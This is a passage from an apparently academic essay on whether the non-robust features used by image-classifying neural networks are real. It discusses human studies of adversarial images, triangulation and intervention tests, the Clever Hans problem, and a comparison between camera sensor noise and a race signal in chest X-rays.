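People did better than chance in every row, but they may have been guessing from colour or rough shape. One image contained a bright orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano". The critics offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives that could also explain the curve. Over ten images, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were chosen this way and 49.8% of the time when they were random, where chance is 25%. The critics also made new static-like images that fooled two networks, and people matched these to their labels no better than chance.

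Zhou and Firestone found that people improved over the eight trials with coloured static, which could mean training helps. But all eight images stayed on the screen, so participants could also have improved by ruling out images they had already used.

They doubted that anyone could identify the target class from the faint changes in a typical adversarial photograph, and they attributed this to the limits of human eyesight, since some of these changes are too small to alter any pixel on a screen. Their critics replied that eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because some attacks use changes that people easily see and ignore, such as a new colour or pose. Each explanation can be true of different patterns. A better display might reveal the faint patterns, but people would still not treat the visible ones as signs of the class.

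Two other studies tested altered photographs. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs using ten networks, each with an added layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does. They showed participants each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The 38 participants made more errors when the change pushed the picture towards the wrong class than when the researchers turned the same change upside down before adding it. When neither answer was correct, people chose the attack's target class more often than chance.

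These changes were up to 32 brightness levels, or 40 when neither answer was correct, which is large enough to notice. Veerabadran and colleagues, in what seems to be the same experiment, put the extra errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. They then removed the time limit and used changes of only 2 to 16 levels. In the most informative version, people saw two copies of one photograph, one pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had to say which looked more like a cat or, at other times, which looked more like a truck. Their preference depended on the question, which poor image quality cannot explain.

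With perturbations of 2 levels, people made the choice predicted from the attack 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A network not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people is real but tiny. If everyone had the same two-point bias on every image and answered independently, a majority vote would need about 2,500 people to match the predicted choice 98% of the time.

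People may also have been responding partly to ordinary shape. Participants preferred images altered using a vision transformer to images altered using a convolutional network, and the transformer's changes followed edges more closely. These experiments show that people are somewhat sensitive to the patterns, but human judgment is not a reliable way to check them.

### Sorting features by type and origin

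Buckner's first proposal is to classify the features, starting from Goh's ensembles and containments, and find out which conditions produce each kind. He suggests that scientists might keep ensembles but have little reason to keep containments, because a better feature can always replace them. In the earlier example, the robust number alone was more useful than the mixture. Buckner describes ensembles as useful and robust, but Goh offered them as examples of useful features that are not robust. Keeping ensembles therefore means accepting that small changes can reverse them.

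To classify the features of a deep network, researchers first have to find them. Freiesleben argues that part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept is present and removing it stops the concept from influencing the network's predictions. He criticises a well-known method, network dissection, for counting a unit as a detector even if its active area overlaps the labelled object by as little as 4%. In one network, the method linked up to 37 units to "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing the units linked to a class reduced performance on that class by only about 8% on average.

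Non-semantic features are even harder to check because nobody can mark where they are in an image. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) warns that mistaken ideas about what networks represent can lead to unjustified beliefs about their reliability.

Buckner hopes that particular design choices or settings will turn out to cause particular features, as spacing caused the checkerboards. The training experiments have begun to identify such causes, but mostly for broad groups of features, such as high frequencies. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes a more precise case. Researchers found the units in an image generator that were producing vertical bars and greyish-violet smudges, and switching those units off improved the pictures. This shows which part of the network was responsible, but not why training produced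 that part.

### Agreement between methods

Buckner next proposes triangulation, which he borrows from sociology. Sociologists often have no fully reliable method, so they ask the same question in several ways and trust an answer more if it keeps coming up. Similarly, a feature that many kinds of network learn from the same images is less likely to be an artefact of one kind of network.

A feature found by several extraction methods is less likely to be an artefact, but how much less likely depends on whether the methods' errors are independent. Suppose each of three methods has a 10% chance of producing a certain artefact. If their errors are independent, all three will produce it only 0.1% of the time. If the artefact comes from something they share, such as convolution or the training images, all three could produce it 10% of the time, and their agreement would be no better evidence than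 a single method's result.

Networks do share such biases. In their last experiment, Zhou and Firestone's critics used 20 abstract images that ten networks of different designs classified confidently. Two networks chosen at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. The critics had picked images on which the networks agreed, and all ten networks were convolutional and trained on ImageNet, so the 90% does not describe networks in general. But the experiment shows that different networks can agree confidently about pictures that show no recognisable object. One possible reason, based on the superposition experiments, is that correlations in the data can lead separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way.

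Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Self-supervised learners made little use of the non-robust features that supervised networks found, but their training may have erased such faint patterns. For example, researchers cannot use a network trained to ignore colour changes to confirm that a colour tint predicts the class. They could check for this problem by planting a pattern of similar strength and form. If a method misses the planted pattern too, its failure to find the natural pattern is not evidence against that pattern.

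Buckner recognises that researchers cannot know what to vary until they know which design choices produce which features. Comparing networks can expose artefacts of the networks, but even a better choice of networks would not expose an artefact of the scanner. The scanner's trace is in the image file before training begins, so every sufficiently sensitive method should find it, and researchers would need images from a different scanner to identify it as an artefact.

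### Changing the cause

Buckner also considers testing features by intervention. When he cycled through one forest in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in the country, so they perfectly predicted that he was in the forest. But medicine that stopped the aura would not have changed the forest, which suggests that the aura was not a feature of it.

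This test would reject even good features, such as a cat's ears, if researchers applied it directly to images, because editing the ears out of a photograph does not change the cat. A pattern in an image is an effect of what the camera recorded, so researchers need to intervene on its possible causes. If the pattern changes when they change the animal but not when they change the camera, it probably carries information about the animal. Buckner himself thinks requiring successful intervention might be too strict for some sciences.

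A similar test exposed Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans could not answer without seeing a human face, because he had learned to read people's expressions. Researchers now use his name for models that succeed by relying on unintended cues.

### Success without understanding

Boge is concerned about the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem. A network might succeed because it has found a pattern that generalizes beyond the training data but that people have no concept for. He does not think the network would have a concept for it either. It would have a functional concept proxy, an internal structure that functions as a concept in some tasks but not in others. The network could then make correct predictions without being able to explain them.

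Boge's leading example is AlphaFold2, which in a 2020 competition predicted about two thirds of the test structures to within the accuracy of laboratory measurements. Those measurements confirm the predictions but don't show which features the network used. An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish an Actually Smart Hans from a Clever Hans, since both do well on it. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the conditions, as they did with the horse.

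Buckner answers that being easy to grasp is only one quality of a good explanation. Others are precision, factual accuracy, agreement with existing theory, and holding when background conditions change. An explanation that uses an invisible feature could do well enough on these to make up for being unintuitive.

*Digging deeper with deep learning?* is less optimistic. It sets out broad conditions for a network to help people understand why something happens, and argues that they are hard to meet under any of several theories of explanation. People could still trust some of a network's predictions, because a prediction can be reliable even if nobody understands it. But its reliability is harder to establish, since people who do not know why a prediction works cannot easily tell when it will stop working.

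Building existing knowledge into the network may help. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that ordinary deep networks do not clearly represent the things they make predictions about, but that basing their design on theory could strengthen the case that they do.

### Sensor noise and race prediction

Camera sensor noise and the signal in X-rays that predicts a patient's race are both useful for prediction, but nobody can identify either by looking at an image. The table applies Buckner's tests to them.

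| Test | Sensor noise | Race signal in chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Right camera out of nine every time | AUC of 0.96–0.98 on a different dataset |
| Known origin | Yes, pixels respond unevenly to light | No |
| Agreement between methods | Yes, and it fits what engineers know about sensors | Yes, but all the methods use hospital images |
| Changing possible causes | Photograph the same scene with another camera | Possible for the equipment but not for the patient's race |
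| Known ways to mislead | Someone can copy the noise into another picture | Several suspected, none established as the main one |

Sensor noise is as unintuitive as the race signal, but it agrees with existing theory and researchers know how someone could fake it. An investigator therefore has good reason to rely on it to identify a camera. A developer who wants to recognise frogs has the same evidence about its origin but a different purpose. The developer has equally good reason to suppress the noise, because a new camera would produce a different pattern.

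The race signal predicts well, but its origin gives less reason to trust it. It may also consist of many patterns, some from patients' bodies and others from the equipment, so a single judgment about whether to trust them all could be wrong.

The fact that a signal in medical images predicts race accurately does not justify letting a diagnostic network use it. If the signal partly reflects how hospitals treat or scan different groups, diagnoses that rely on it could become less accurate when those practices change. Hospitals can watch for this by comparing the network's missed diagnoses and false alarms across patient groups, even if they don't know where the signal comes from.
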